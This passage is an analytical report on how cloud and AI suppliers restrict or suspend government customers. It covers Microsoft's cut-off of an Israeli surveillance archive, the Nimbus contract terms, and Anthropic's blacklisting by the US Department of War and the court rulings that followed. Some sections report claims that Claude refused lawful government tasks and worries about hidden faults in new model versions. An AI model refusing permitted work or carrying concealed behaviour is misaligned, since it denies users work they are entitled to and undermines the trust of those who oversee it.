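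A public investigation gives the customer time to wind down, even if the provider doesn't intend that. If the violation is storing an archive, the customer can use that time to move the archive elsewhere. Freezing the data at the start of the review would have prevented this, but it would also have punished the customer before any finding and left Microsoft holding millions of private phone calls.

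The cut-off may have done harm that Israel did not intend to reveal. The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* reported in October 2026 on the American prosecution of Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a man from Gaza accused of taking part in the October 2023 attack. The Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, had recorded 50 of his calls and given six to the FBI. According to a document that a Shin Bet representative gave the FBI, Israeli authorities have been unable to open the originals since September 2025 because Microsoft blocked the cloud service where they were stored. Al-Muhtadi has asked the court to halt authentication of the copies, and no ruling had been reported as of October 2026.

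If the filing is accurate, the backup was incomplete, and the cut-off also affected evidence that another agency had gathered about a named suspect. A clause could let the provider keep a sealed copy of the disabled data and open it only on a court's order. The customer could then still use the archive as evidence but not for surveillance. Israel would have to trust Microsoft with the sealed copy, and European privacy regulators might object to a company keeping it.

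### The rival's offer

A suspended customer loses the difference in value between the service and its best replacement, plus the cost of moving. In the earlier example, the interior ministry gained 50 million from misuse and would lose 400 million if it lost access entirely. If a rival will supply the same service at the same price and moving costs 10 million, the ministry loses only 10 million, so it will go ahead with the misuse even if the provider is certain to detect it and respond.

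Storage is much easier to replace than desktop software. Globes reported that by May 2026 Israeli defence units were estimated to have moved a significant part of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft mainly with simple applications. The defence ministry kept its Office and Windows licences despite pressure from the finance ministry to switch to Google's software. Microsoft therefore had more power over the defence ministry through products that had little to do with the surveillance. Using that power would have been a far harsher step, and would have raised Berger's question of whether a company that objects to a surveillance programme should also worry about the government's use of Word and Excel.

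Berger warns that security agencies may avoid private suppliers, especially foreign ones, if companies cut them off more often. Other governments have the same reason to be wary, including the European ones that Microsoft has promised continuity of service. Israel responded by shifting work to the two suppliers whose contracts reportedly prevented them from cutting off services as Microsoft had.

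### Consequences inside Microsoft

Rights groups, including Amnesty International and Access Now, wanted Microsoft to go further. In a letter that Human Rights Watch (2025) published on 10 October, they asked the company to suspend all business that contributed to grave abuses by the Israeli military and other government bodies. A group of 60 investors demanded a report on human rights violations involving Microsoft's products. In December 2025 shareholders also considered a proposal for a report on the risks of operating in countries with serious human rights problems.

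Microsoft's headquarters sent a team to Israel in spring 2026 to examine the local sales department's work with the defence ministry. In May the company announced that Alon Haimovich, who had run its Israeli subsidiary for four years, was leaving. Several other managers left too. Globes and Ynetnews both tied the departures to the investigation, which also looked at other military units. Microsoft did not give this as a reason. Its statement, quoted in The National (2026), praised Haimovich's record, while No Azure for Apartheid accused the company of covering up its actions. Globes also reported that the French subsidiary would temporarily run the Israeli one, but company sources denied this to Ynetnews.

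Covington's factual findings did not change after September. The final report does not mention the departures, and The Decoder pointed out that nobody had established what exactly the military stored or how it used it. Microsoft promised five improvements:

- stricter review of national security deals before signing
- a closer look at how it handles staff security clearances in certain countries
- periodic reviews of its policies as circumstances change
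- clearer guidance for employees on acceptable use
- better ways for employees to raise concerns, including an anonymous channel called Trusted Technology Review

The second of these probably matters most for enforcement. An employee with a foreign security clearance may know what a customer is doing but be legally barred from telling headquarters. The *Guardian* reported that the investigation had also considered whether Israeli staff felt divided loyalties between the company and the military. A provider whose staff hold such clearances could require that at least one person with authority to make a finding is also cleared to hear the evidence.

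None of the five steps commits Microsoft to suspend anyone. Protests continued after the report. ynet's *הצטרפו לאינתיפאדת עובדים. מיקרוסופט מזינה רצח עם בפלסטין* (2026) reported that a Microsoft technician in Italy resigned in July 2026 over the company's support for Unit 8200 and urged colleagues to use their power as the people who build its technology. The ministry's contract comes up for renewal at the end of 2026. Both sides reportedly want to renew it on a smaller scale, so Microsoft has kept the ministry as a customer, though with much less business.

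### The Nimbus contract

Microsoft bid for Nimbus in 2021 and lost to Google and Amazon. It challenged the decision in court and later withdrew, according to Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure*. The contract is worth $1.2 billion and covers ordinary ministries as well as the security services. Biddle (2024) reported in *Israeli Weapons Firms Required to Buy Cloud Services From Google and Amazon* that both the defence ministry and the military are customers.

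In October 2025 the three outlets that had exposed the call archive published an investigation into the Nimbus terms. According to The Wire, it drew on people familiar with the negotiations and on leaked documents from Israel's finance ministry, including a finalised version of the contract. Israel had anticipated legal challenges over its use of the technology in Gaza and the West Bank and had written the contract with them in mind.

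Globes' *Amazon, Google communicate with Israeli gov't through secret code* reports that the Nimbus terms bar Amazon and Google from suspending or revoking the government's access, even if it uses the technology in a way that violates their terms of use. A company that withdraws unilaterally faces heavy sanctions, and disputes go to arbitration. The companies also had to build data centres in Israel, which keeps most of the data out of reach of foreign regulators, though most of the AI processing still took place abroad.

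Another term concerns foreign courts and police. They sometimes order a cloud company to hand over a customer's data and forbid it to tell the customer. Under what the documents call the "winking mechanism", the company responds by paying the Israeli government a sum that identifies the country. It takes the country's telephone code and adds zeros to make four digits:

| Country demanding the data | Telephone code | Payment in shekels |
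|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1,000 |
| Italy | 39 | 3,900 |
| Ireland | 353 | 3,530 |
| A country the company cannot legally identify | none | 100,000 |

The company has to make the last payment within 24 hours. In effect this is a small trigger that protects the customer, and it is drafted much more tightly than most usage policies. The condition is an observable event and the payment is a fixed amount, so nobody has to exercise judgment. Even a company that says nothing about the country has to send a signal. The American coup clause had no deadline, which is how officials avoided applying it to Egypt.

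The *Guardian* presented a legal opinion that the mechanism circumvents American and European laws against disclosing such orders. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, said it had no processes "to circumvent our confidentiality obligations on lawfully binding orders". The Israeli finance ministry called the claim that its suppliers break the law "false, irresponsible, and baseless". It added that the agreements were confidential and that strict obligations in them guaranteed "Israel's vital interests", but it did not deny the ban on suspension.

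Google had described the contract differently before the leak. In *Google Workers Revolt Over $1.2 Billion Contract With Israel*, a TIME report of April 2024, a spokesperson said that Nimbus was for ministries such as finance, health and education, that Google's work was not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads, and that all cloud customers must follow Google's terms of service and acceptable use policy. The requirement to follow the policy is compatible with the leaked clause, since Israel may have to follow it even if a breach gives Google no right to suspend service.

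AWS also said that it has no visibility into its customers' workloads. Microsoft said much the same about itself, but it had the power to act on what its business records showed. A company that has signed away that power has little reason to search its records, and some reason not to, since it might find something embarrassing that it could not act on. The EFF, an American digital rights group, has been asking Amazon and Google since late 2024 how they are dealing with the risks of Nimbus. It says that Amazon ignored its letters, that Google repeatedly promised a response, and that neither had taken meaningful action more than a year and a half later.

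### The two designs compared

The table shows how each arrangement handles the six parts of a suspension clause. The Nimbus column relies on press accounts of the leaked documents.

| Part | Microsoft's standard terms, as it applied them in 2025 | Project Nimbus |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Breach of the terms of service, including use for mass surveillance of civilians | None; a breach of the terms of use does not justify suspension |
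| Evidence | No published standard; business records that supported parts of a press report were enough | Irrelevant to suspension |
| Finding | Microsoft's own, after a law firm's review; the ministry had a chance to respond | Arbitrators settle disputes |
| Action | Disabling specified subscriptions, storage and AI services | Service continues; a company that withdraws faces heavy sanctions |
| Wind-down | None announced, though the public review gave the unit about seven weeks | None needed |
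| Restoration | No published conditions | None needed |

Israel had good reasons to want the Nimbus terms. A state that puts its health and finance ministries on foreign servers needs to know that a protest or new policy in the United States will not shut them down. Nayara Energy's week without email shows how disruptive a sudden cut-off can be. Microsoft's record would not reassure such a customer, because it cleared Israel's defense ministry in May and then disabled some of the ministry's services in September, under a standard it has never published.

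The flaw in Nimbus is that the army gets the same protection as the health ministry. One contract covers both, so the promise of uninterrupted service for hospitals also applies to intelligence work. Britain faced a similar difficulty with the F-35 spare parts pool, but that pool already existed, whereas the parties to Nimbus could have written separate terms for the defence ministry in 2021. Google has described the contract as civilian, which suggests it could have justified separate terms in the negotiations, though Israel might then have given the work to another bidder.

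The penalties bind Google and Amazon in the way Schelling described, but they make credible a promise never to suspend access. Suspending would already lose the companies revenue and provoke retaliation, and the contractual sanctions add to these deterrents. The companies can also truthfully tell protesting employees that the contract constrains them, although they chose to sign it. Both companies fired employees who had publicly criticized their contracts with Israel.

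The ban would be hardest to honour if the US government ordered the companies to stop providing service. A contract with Israel can't release an American company from American law, so the ban protects Israel far more against the companies' own decisions to stop than against an order from Washington.

### Was there a trigger before the press acted?

Microsoft says its terms barred mass surveillance, and the contract made it easy for the company to end services unilaterally, which fits the definition of a discretionary trigger. Microsoft did not use this trigger for about three years. It describes the checks in its human rights programme as continuous, but the review it reported in May 2025 missed an archive on its own servers.

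Microsoft's description of the rule also became more specific under pressure. In May, the company summarised its terms as requiring human oversight and access controls and forbidding unlawful or harmful uses. It did not name mass surveillance as a forbidden use until August, after the *Guardian* had described it. Smith wrote that Microsoft had insisted on the principle for more than two decades. That may well be true, but a customer reading the May statement would not have known that it would lose service for storing phone calls in bulk.

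Microsoft's emergency support for Israel after the October 2023 attack is evidence that a provider can control how a military customer uses its services when each use needs approval. To help rescue hostages, Microsoft gave the government special access beyond its commercial contract, and it says it approved some requests and refused others. It did not have that control in the ordinary commercial relationship, where the customer could start a new use without asking. A provider could require case-by-case approval for a short list of sensitive services, such as bulk transcription of intercepted calls, and leave the rest alone.

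Public exposure seems to have influenced Microsoft in two ways. The *Guardian*'s sources supplied evidence that the company had not found, and the outcry made it harder to do nothing. Protesters had interrupted its executives at company events, and in August they broke into Smith's office. It is impossible to say whether Microsoft would have acted on the evidence alone, since the evidence and the pressure came together.

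Berger argues that companies may be the only effective check on agencies such as Unit 8200, because courts tend to defer to governments on national security and internal watchdogs are weak. British judges showed this deference when they declined to review the F-35 exemption. But companies that act only after journalists have found insiders willing to talk will miss most misuse. Company checks also missed misuse at spyware vendors, where outside researchers exposed the abusive clients.

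A newer complaint against Microsoft followed the same route but also involved a regulator. On 7 December 2026, the Dutch group The Rights Forum and the campaign group Eko asked the Dutch data protection authority to investigate Microsoft's hosting of Al Munasseq, an app through which Palestinians must request Israeli permits to work, travel for medical care or visit family. Anadolu's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app* reports that the complaint relies on internal Microsoft records from a whistleblower, which Amnesty International's Security Lab reviewed. Microsoft had opened a channel for such reports about a year earlier, but these records reached the regulator through campaigners.

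## Anthropic and the US Department of War

Israel responded to Microsoft's cut-off by moving work to the company's rivals. The American government treated Anthropic more harshly, even though Anthropic had not cut off anyone. In early 2026, it blacklisted the company after Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions from its terms for military customers. Two courts have since ruled on the blacklist, with opposite results.

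Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The customer was the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has called the Department of War since September 2025.

### Two restrictions

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Department began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other contractors' platforms. Anthropic loosened its usage policy for these customers, and by January 2026 the policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. It continued to prohibit mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks a target and launches a strike on its own.

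The Department worked under these terms for about two years. During that time it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after eighteen months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Its officials first recorded a concern about Anthropic as a supply chain risk on 2 March 2026, after the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, had announced the blacklist.

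### What Anthropic could and could not control

Claude Gov is a customer-hosted deployment. Anthropic's technical role ends when it delivers the model to the Department or one of its main contractors. The deployed model is static, and Anthropic cannot access it, change it or shut it down. To supply a new version, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Department and its cloud companies test before approving it.

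Anthropic also can't see what military users type. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic has no access to the scores, and the scoring system cannot block anything. The Italian services' audit register for Paragon's spyware similarly left evidence of misuse with the customer. If an analyst had used Claude to sift Americans' messages in bulk, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak. It could then have complained, ended the contract or declined to supply the next model.

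Some limits remain wherever the model runs, because they come from training. Anthropic trains Claude to follow certain principles and to refuse some tasks, such as helping to make biological weapons. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic and its partners adjusted the service. Lin found no sign that the agency thought the refusals were malicious or was unhappy with the adjustment, but government lawyers cited the incident repeatedly.

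### The demand for "any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's AI platform. The Department asked Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued a strategy memorandum that required "any lawful use" language in every Department contract for AI services. The Department had already made this demand in negotiations, but the memorandum made it a general rule. Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Anthropic, then had much less room to make an exception for one supplier.

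Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the two restrictions to Michael in a series of emails. He argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He also argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for use in weapons and that mistakes could be grave. The weapons objection might fade as models improve, but the surveillance objection is harder to settle with an "any lawful use" clause because it concerns gaps in the law itself.

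The Department answered that elected officials, Congress and the courts decide what the military may do, and that a vendor should not add its own limits. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised the same concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the final break. Amodei publicly conceded part of the Department's point, saying that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

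### Exceptions by telephone

Michael later accused Anthropic of demanding "an approval role in the operational decision chain". When pressed in the litigation for the basis of this claim, he described a negotiating meeting on 4 December 2025. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Department would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its red lines. Lin interpreted this as an offer to relax the usage policy, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other say over operations.

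Both descriptions can be accurate. An exception makes a prohibition less strict, but it may also make the prohibition harder to work with for an officer who needs an answer during an attack. Under a flat ban, the officer knows in advance that Claude is unavailable and can plan to use another system. If the company can waive the ban by telephone, the plan depends on whether somebody answers and what that person thinks of the operation. The offer also weakened Anthropic's claim that it did not interfere in particular operations, since each call would have concerned one.

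An exception that both sides had defined in advance, such as defence against incoming missiles, would have given the Department the same flexibility without the call. Anthropic could have asked for a report afterwards.

### The ultimatum and the Defense Production Act

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the Department would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Department, its partners or any other agency. The Department might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

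Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, early in the Korean War. Its first title lets the president require companies to accept contracts that he considers necessary for national defence and to fill them ahead of other orders. A company that wilfully disobeys commits a crime.

The Act clearly lets the government move ahead of other customers for something a company already sells, but it is much less clear whether the government can also change the terms of sale. Under the Commerce Department's rules for priority orders, a supplier may reject an order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms, or if the order is for something it does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that both exceptions covered an order for Claude without the two restrictions. The government could have replied that Anthropic has no regular terms because it negotiates different ones with different agencies,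 and that the same rules let the Commerce Department direct a supplier to accept an order anyway.

An order to retrain the model would have been harder to defend. Anthropic could have argued that the government was forcing it to build a new product, and perhaps that this was compelled speech. The president could not easily have gone beyond the Act either, because the Supreme Court held in 1952 that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. Hegseth did not carry out the threat, so no court had to decide these questions.

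Forcing Anthropic to supply the model would also have changed little at first, because the Department already had it on its own systems. The contract forbade the two uses, but only the model's training could have hindered them in practice. The Department lacked Anthropic's permission and a guarantee of future models.

Lin thought the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the other as a danger to it. A defender of Hegseth could reply that a supplier can be both, and that a military should worry about depending on an unreliable supplier. But forcing Anthropic to keep supplying the military would have deepened that dependence.

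### Blacklist and phase-out

Amodei published his refusal on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Department the access it wanted. President Trump announced the government's response the next day, 73 minutes before Hegseth's deadline.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 27 February, 3:47 p.m. | Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with six months for agencies such as the Department to phase it out |
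| 27 February, about an hour later | Hegseth orders the supply chain designation and forbids military contractors "any commercial activity with Anthropic" |
| 2 March | Michael writes a four-page memo justifying the designation |
| 3 March | Hegseth signs the formal determination |
| 4 March | Anthropic receives notice; Michael emails Amodei that they are "very close" to a deal |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in two courts |
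| 26 March | Lin temporarily blocks the directives and one of two designations |
| 8 April | The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, declines to suspend the other |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic |
| 25 September | The D.C. Circuit rules for the Department |

The Treasury, the State Department, the housing finance regulator and others dropped Claude within days. The military's chief information officer ordered all units to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Lin dates the order to 5 March, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) dates it to 6 March. The period therefore ended in early September.

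It is unclear when the military stopped using Claude, or whether it has stopped completely. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the Department cancelled its contracts and began removing Claude after the March notice. But government lawyers later argued to Lin that Anthropic had suffered little harm because its federal contracts had not ended. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, part of the Department, had started using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model for finding software flaws.

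The Department required Anthropic to keep supplying, for months, a product it called a threat, and Anthropic argued that this long phase-out undermined the claim of danger. The phase-out may simply reflect that a military cannot safely remove a tool from working systems overnight. If so, it also shows how much the Department valued a wind-down period.

### What the blacklist cost

Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected with the Department by 50% to 100%. It estimated that its total 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a two-billion-dollar loss would be ten times the maximum payment under the July 2025 agreement.

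Anthropic made these forecasts as the plaintiff and had reason to make them large. Some of the damage was already visible before Lin's injunction. Defence contractors had started reviewing their use of Claude, and a partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year had moved work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model. More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic in alarm. The government noted that Anthropic's revenue grew that spring, but Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was by then in force. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* quotes the D.C. Circuit's April order, which described a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

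Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity was the most damaging part because it covered business that had nothing to do with the military. A bank, airline or chipmaker with a defence contract would have had to choose between that contract and using Claude. The government conceded in court that no statute authorised the ban, and its lawyers stopped defending it. But Hegseth never withdrew it, and the government would not agree to an injunction.

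### The "kill switch" argument

In a memo of 2 March, Michael described the Department's central fear, that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it felt that the military had crossed one of its red lines. On 17 March he told the court that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to do so.

Anthropic replied with sworn statements from its chief scientist and its head of public sector business that the company had no means of doing this. The government offered no evidence to the contrary. In his next declaration, a week later, Michael no longer mentioned a remote shutdown and discussed only the risk in new versions. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not the Department's "true concern".

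The replacement argument was that Anthropic might supply a new version with hidden faults that reflected its moral and political views. Lin answered that the Department tests each model before using it and decides when to install a new one, and that any software vendor could attempt the same sabotage. Her reply is a strong answer to the claim that Anthropic was unusually dangerous. It is a weaker answer to the general worry about hidden faults, because testers can try only some of the situations in which a model will be used, and nobody can yet inspect a large model thoroughly enough to rule out hidden behaviour. At the D.C. Circuit hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

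A third version of the argument is that, even without sabotage, Claude might refuse a lawful task at a bad moment because Anthropic had trained it to refuse tasks of that kind. This version persuaded the appeals court.

Michael also cited a question that an Anthropic executive had put to a software company that supported the military. The executive had asked about the use of Claude in an operation, and Michael took this as questioning whether the use was proper. Nobody has established whether the executive's concern was moral, legal or technical. Anthropic took no steps to stop the use, and before the blacklist Amodei told the Department that the company had no objection to it. The question still mattered because the contract evidently gave the two sides no agreed way to raise it. A customer that hears such a question second-hand during a military operation can't tell whether the supplier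 is merely curious or is starting to withdraw the service.

### Lin's ruling

Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost everything. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public statements. In his memo, Michael had written that Anthropic's "risk level escalated" partly because it was growing more hostile toward the Department in the press. Hegseth had denounced the company's arrogance and rhetoric. Lin concluded that the two men wanted to make a public example of a critic.

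Lin also relied on what officials did at the time. The Department had praised Claude and kept negotiating after the designation, and the White House had discussed new work with Anthropic on Mythos. She thought no one who feared a saboteur would behave that way. The government argued that it would have made the same assessment if Anthropic had refused the contract term in silence. She rejected that argument because the same restrictions had caused no concern for two years.

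Lin also held that Anthropic did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk, that Hegseth had no authority for his ban on commercial activity, and that the designation was arbitrary and its stated reasons appeared to be a pretext. She found procedural faults as well. The law Hegseth used required him to decide, with reasons, that no milder measure would work and to explain this to Congress, but the six identical letters he sent to congressional committees did not discuss any milder measure. Regulations also called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. The Department instead used one by Michael, who ran research and engineering and was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. He wrote it on the first working day after Hegseth announced the result. Lin held that the government denied Anthropic due process by acting without first giving it either the reasons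 or a chance to answer them. She thought a conversation could have cleared up the mistake about remote access.

Lin accepted that the Department may choose its own suppliers, and her order does not require it to buy Claude. She also rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's order breached the separation of powers, because the company had not argued the point fully.

Joel Thayer, a fellow at a think tank close to the administration who had supported the government in the Washington case, responded to Lin's ruling the next day in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He agreed that national security should not end judicial review, but thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of a critical system "reserves control over lawful military uses". On this view, a vendor creates a problem for the military as soon as it claims that control,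 however it intends to use it.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Four weeks after Lin's decision, a panel of the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Rao joined him.

Katsas began with Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude to stop the model from doing certain things. These restrictions had more than once prevented Claude from carrying out tasks for government users. A dispute had also arisen over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an operation then under way abroad, which left the Department unsure whether the model would perform as needed. The majority held that the Department therefore had "ample support" for finding a security risk. At the hearing, Katsas had said that the model "might not work in ways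 the government wants it to work".

The majority agreed with Lin that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but disagreed with her about what caused the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the passage. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Department had responded by giving it a contract. The Department kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of AI weapons in January 2026, and acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term. Katsas conceded that Hegseth's post was "pungent" but read it as a complaint about a business deal.

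The timing fits both readings, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a refusal to sign and a public criticism, and the government acted the next day. Katsas's account explains some of Lin's evidence less well, especially the passages in Michael's memo that cite Anthropic's behaviour in the press as a reason for the designation. But it better explains why years of criticism had no consequences until the talks failed.

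On due process, the majority held that the Department had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons for it, and had given it a fair chance to object afterwards. Anthropic (2026) said in its brief that it did not receive the determination, dated 3 March, until 19 March, ten days after it sued.

### Two statutes, two results

Hegseth had used two laws at once, and Congress had assigned challenges under them to different courts. Anthropic therefore had to bring two cases about what was largely one decision.

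| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence legislation for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Feared conduct | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, or otherwise subverting a national security system | The first two, plus extracting data or "otherwise manipulat[ing]" information technology products |
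| Notice to the company | The statute does not require it in advance | Required in advance, unless an urgent security interest justifies delay |
| Reviewing court | A federal trial court | Only the D.C. Circuit |
| Outcome | Lin set the designation aside | The majority upheld it |

Under the older law, the government had to treat Anthropic as a possible adversary. Lin held that Congress had aimed the law at covert acts, such as planting malicious code, and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on a contract term. The newer law covers "any person", so the Department did not have to show that Anthropic was hostile to the United States. It also contains the looser verb "manipulate", and a company that trains a model to refuse certain tasks is, in a plain sense, manipulating how the product works.

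However, "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that starts with sabotage and malice, and lawyers often read the last item in such a list in light of the others. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, and argues that Congress's statements about the threats it had in mind support the opposite conclusion.

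The wording explains only part of the difference. Lin also considered Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on commercial activity, which made the government's conduct look more like punishment. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion from the Department's supply chain. The constitutional questions were the same in both courts, so on those the judges disagreed about the facts and about how far to trust the Department's judgment.

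Together, the rulings leave the Department free to keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it. Lin's order removes the directive to civilian agencies and the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic.

### The dissent and the petition

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, an appointee of President George H. W. Bush, dissented in Washington. According to Reason, she concluded that the statute did not authorise the action against Anthropic, so she did not need to decide the free speech question. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports instead in its summary that she thought Anthropic did meet the definition of a supply chain risk. This is almost certainly a mistake, because that view would have given her no reason to dissent on the statute.

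It also conflicts with what Henderson said at the hearing. According to Law & Crime, she suggested that words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously" require a bad actor, and she saw no evidence of one. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes her calling the designation "a spectacular overreach by the department".

On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel, or the full court, to rehear the case. The company argues that the majority gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors who have shown no bad motive, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. The company also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* lists the former CIA director Leon Panetta among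 those who urged the full court to take the case.

The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. But three cases are a small sample, and full courts grant very few requests for rehearing.

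In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome suggest that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A contractor that stops will be doing voluntarily much of what Hegseth's ban demanded without legal authority. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, complains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling has left contractors less certain about which conduct counts as a risk.

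### Why an unenforceable limit looked like a threat

The Department spent months trying to remove Anthropic's restrictions and then blacklisted the company, even though it could have kept the old terms and quietly ignored them. Anthropic had almost no chance of detecting misuse.

One explanation is that the Department intended to obey its contracts. Military lawyers check the terms of a licence, and staff who see a breach of a written ban can take it to Congress or the press, as Microsoft's experience with Unit 8200 suggests. The Department's own people would then have enforced the restrictions without any monitoring by Anthropic. Hegseth's general rule for AI contracts suggests the Department also worried that if one vendor could keep its own limits, others might ask for the same.

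Within weeks, Anthropic proved that it could not shut the model down remotely. Whatever the motive, the Department then turned to the risk from new versions and trained refusals, which a provider of any AI model will find much harder to disprove. Anthropic had reserved the power to say which uses were acceptable. The Department treated that power as a threat, although Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and had never tried to stop an operation.

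In the interior ministry example, the provider risked retaliation by suspending a customer, but Anthropic faced it merely for keeping a clause. Suppose another provider has a government contract worth $200 million and believes that a blacklist would cost it $2 billion. If insisting on its restrictions means a 10% chance of a blacklist, the expected cost is 0.10 × $2 billion = $200 million, as much as the whole contract, before anyone has misused anything. If courts confine the blacklist to military work, as Lin did, and the loss falls to $500 million, the expected cost is $50 million. Litigation over the scope of retaliation therefore affects whether other companies will ask for restrictions at all.

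Anthropic's refusal shows that a provider may keep to a restriction even when doing so harms it greatly, which should make its other commitments more believable. The refusal did less to persuade the Department that service would continue. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier if it wanted to leave, but he made the offer by email during the dispute, and it covered only a departure the Department had chosen. A contractual duty to keep supplying for a fixed period after any dispute, with damages for breach, would have directly addressed Michael's fear of losing Claude in the middle of an operation.

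## OpenAI's Pentagon agreement and the "any lawful use" standard

Hours after Hegseth announced the blacklist, OpenAI agreed to supply its models for the Department's classified work. It accepted wording that Anthropic had refused, which lets the Department use the models for "all lawful purposes". It also declared three red lines, two of them the same as Anthropic's: no mass surveillance inside the United States, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring.

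OpenAI argues in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that its limits are easier to enforce than those in Anthropic's earlier contract. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar, disputes much of this in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026). She also quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitting that the deal was "rushed" and "looked opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI and the department had negotiated it in a few days.

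### What OpenAI published

OpenAI has quoted some passages of the agreement and described others in its own words. The table separates the quotations from the descriptions because only the contract binds the Department.

| Subject | Contract language that OpenAI quotes | OpenAI's description |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | "All lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and "well-established safety and oversight protocols" | Three red lines apply |
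| Autonomous weapons | The system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control | The system cannot power autonomous weapons |
| High-stakes decisions | The system will not take over decisions that need a human's approval under the same authorities | No use for such decisions |
| Surveillance (February) | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with these authorities" | The Department considers mass domestic surveillance illegal |
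| Surveillance (added 2 March) | No intentional domestic surveillance, including deliberate tracking with personal data bought commercially | Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement |
| Later changes in the law | None | Today's laws and policies remain the standard |
| Hosting and safety system | None | Cloud only; OpenAI runs the safety system with "full discretion" |
| Staff | None | Security-cleared engineers and safety researchers take part |
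| Termination | None | OpenAI "could terminate" the contract if the Department broke its terms |

The March wording followed a public backlash. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a user boycott had helped push Claude to the top of the App Store.

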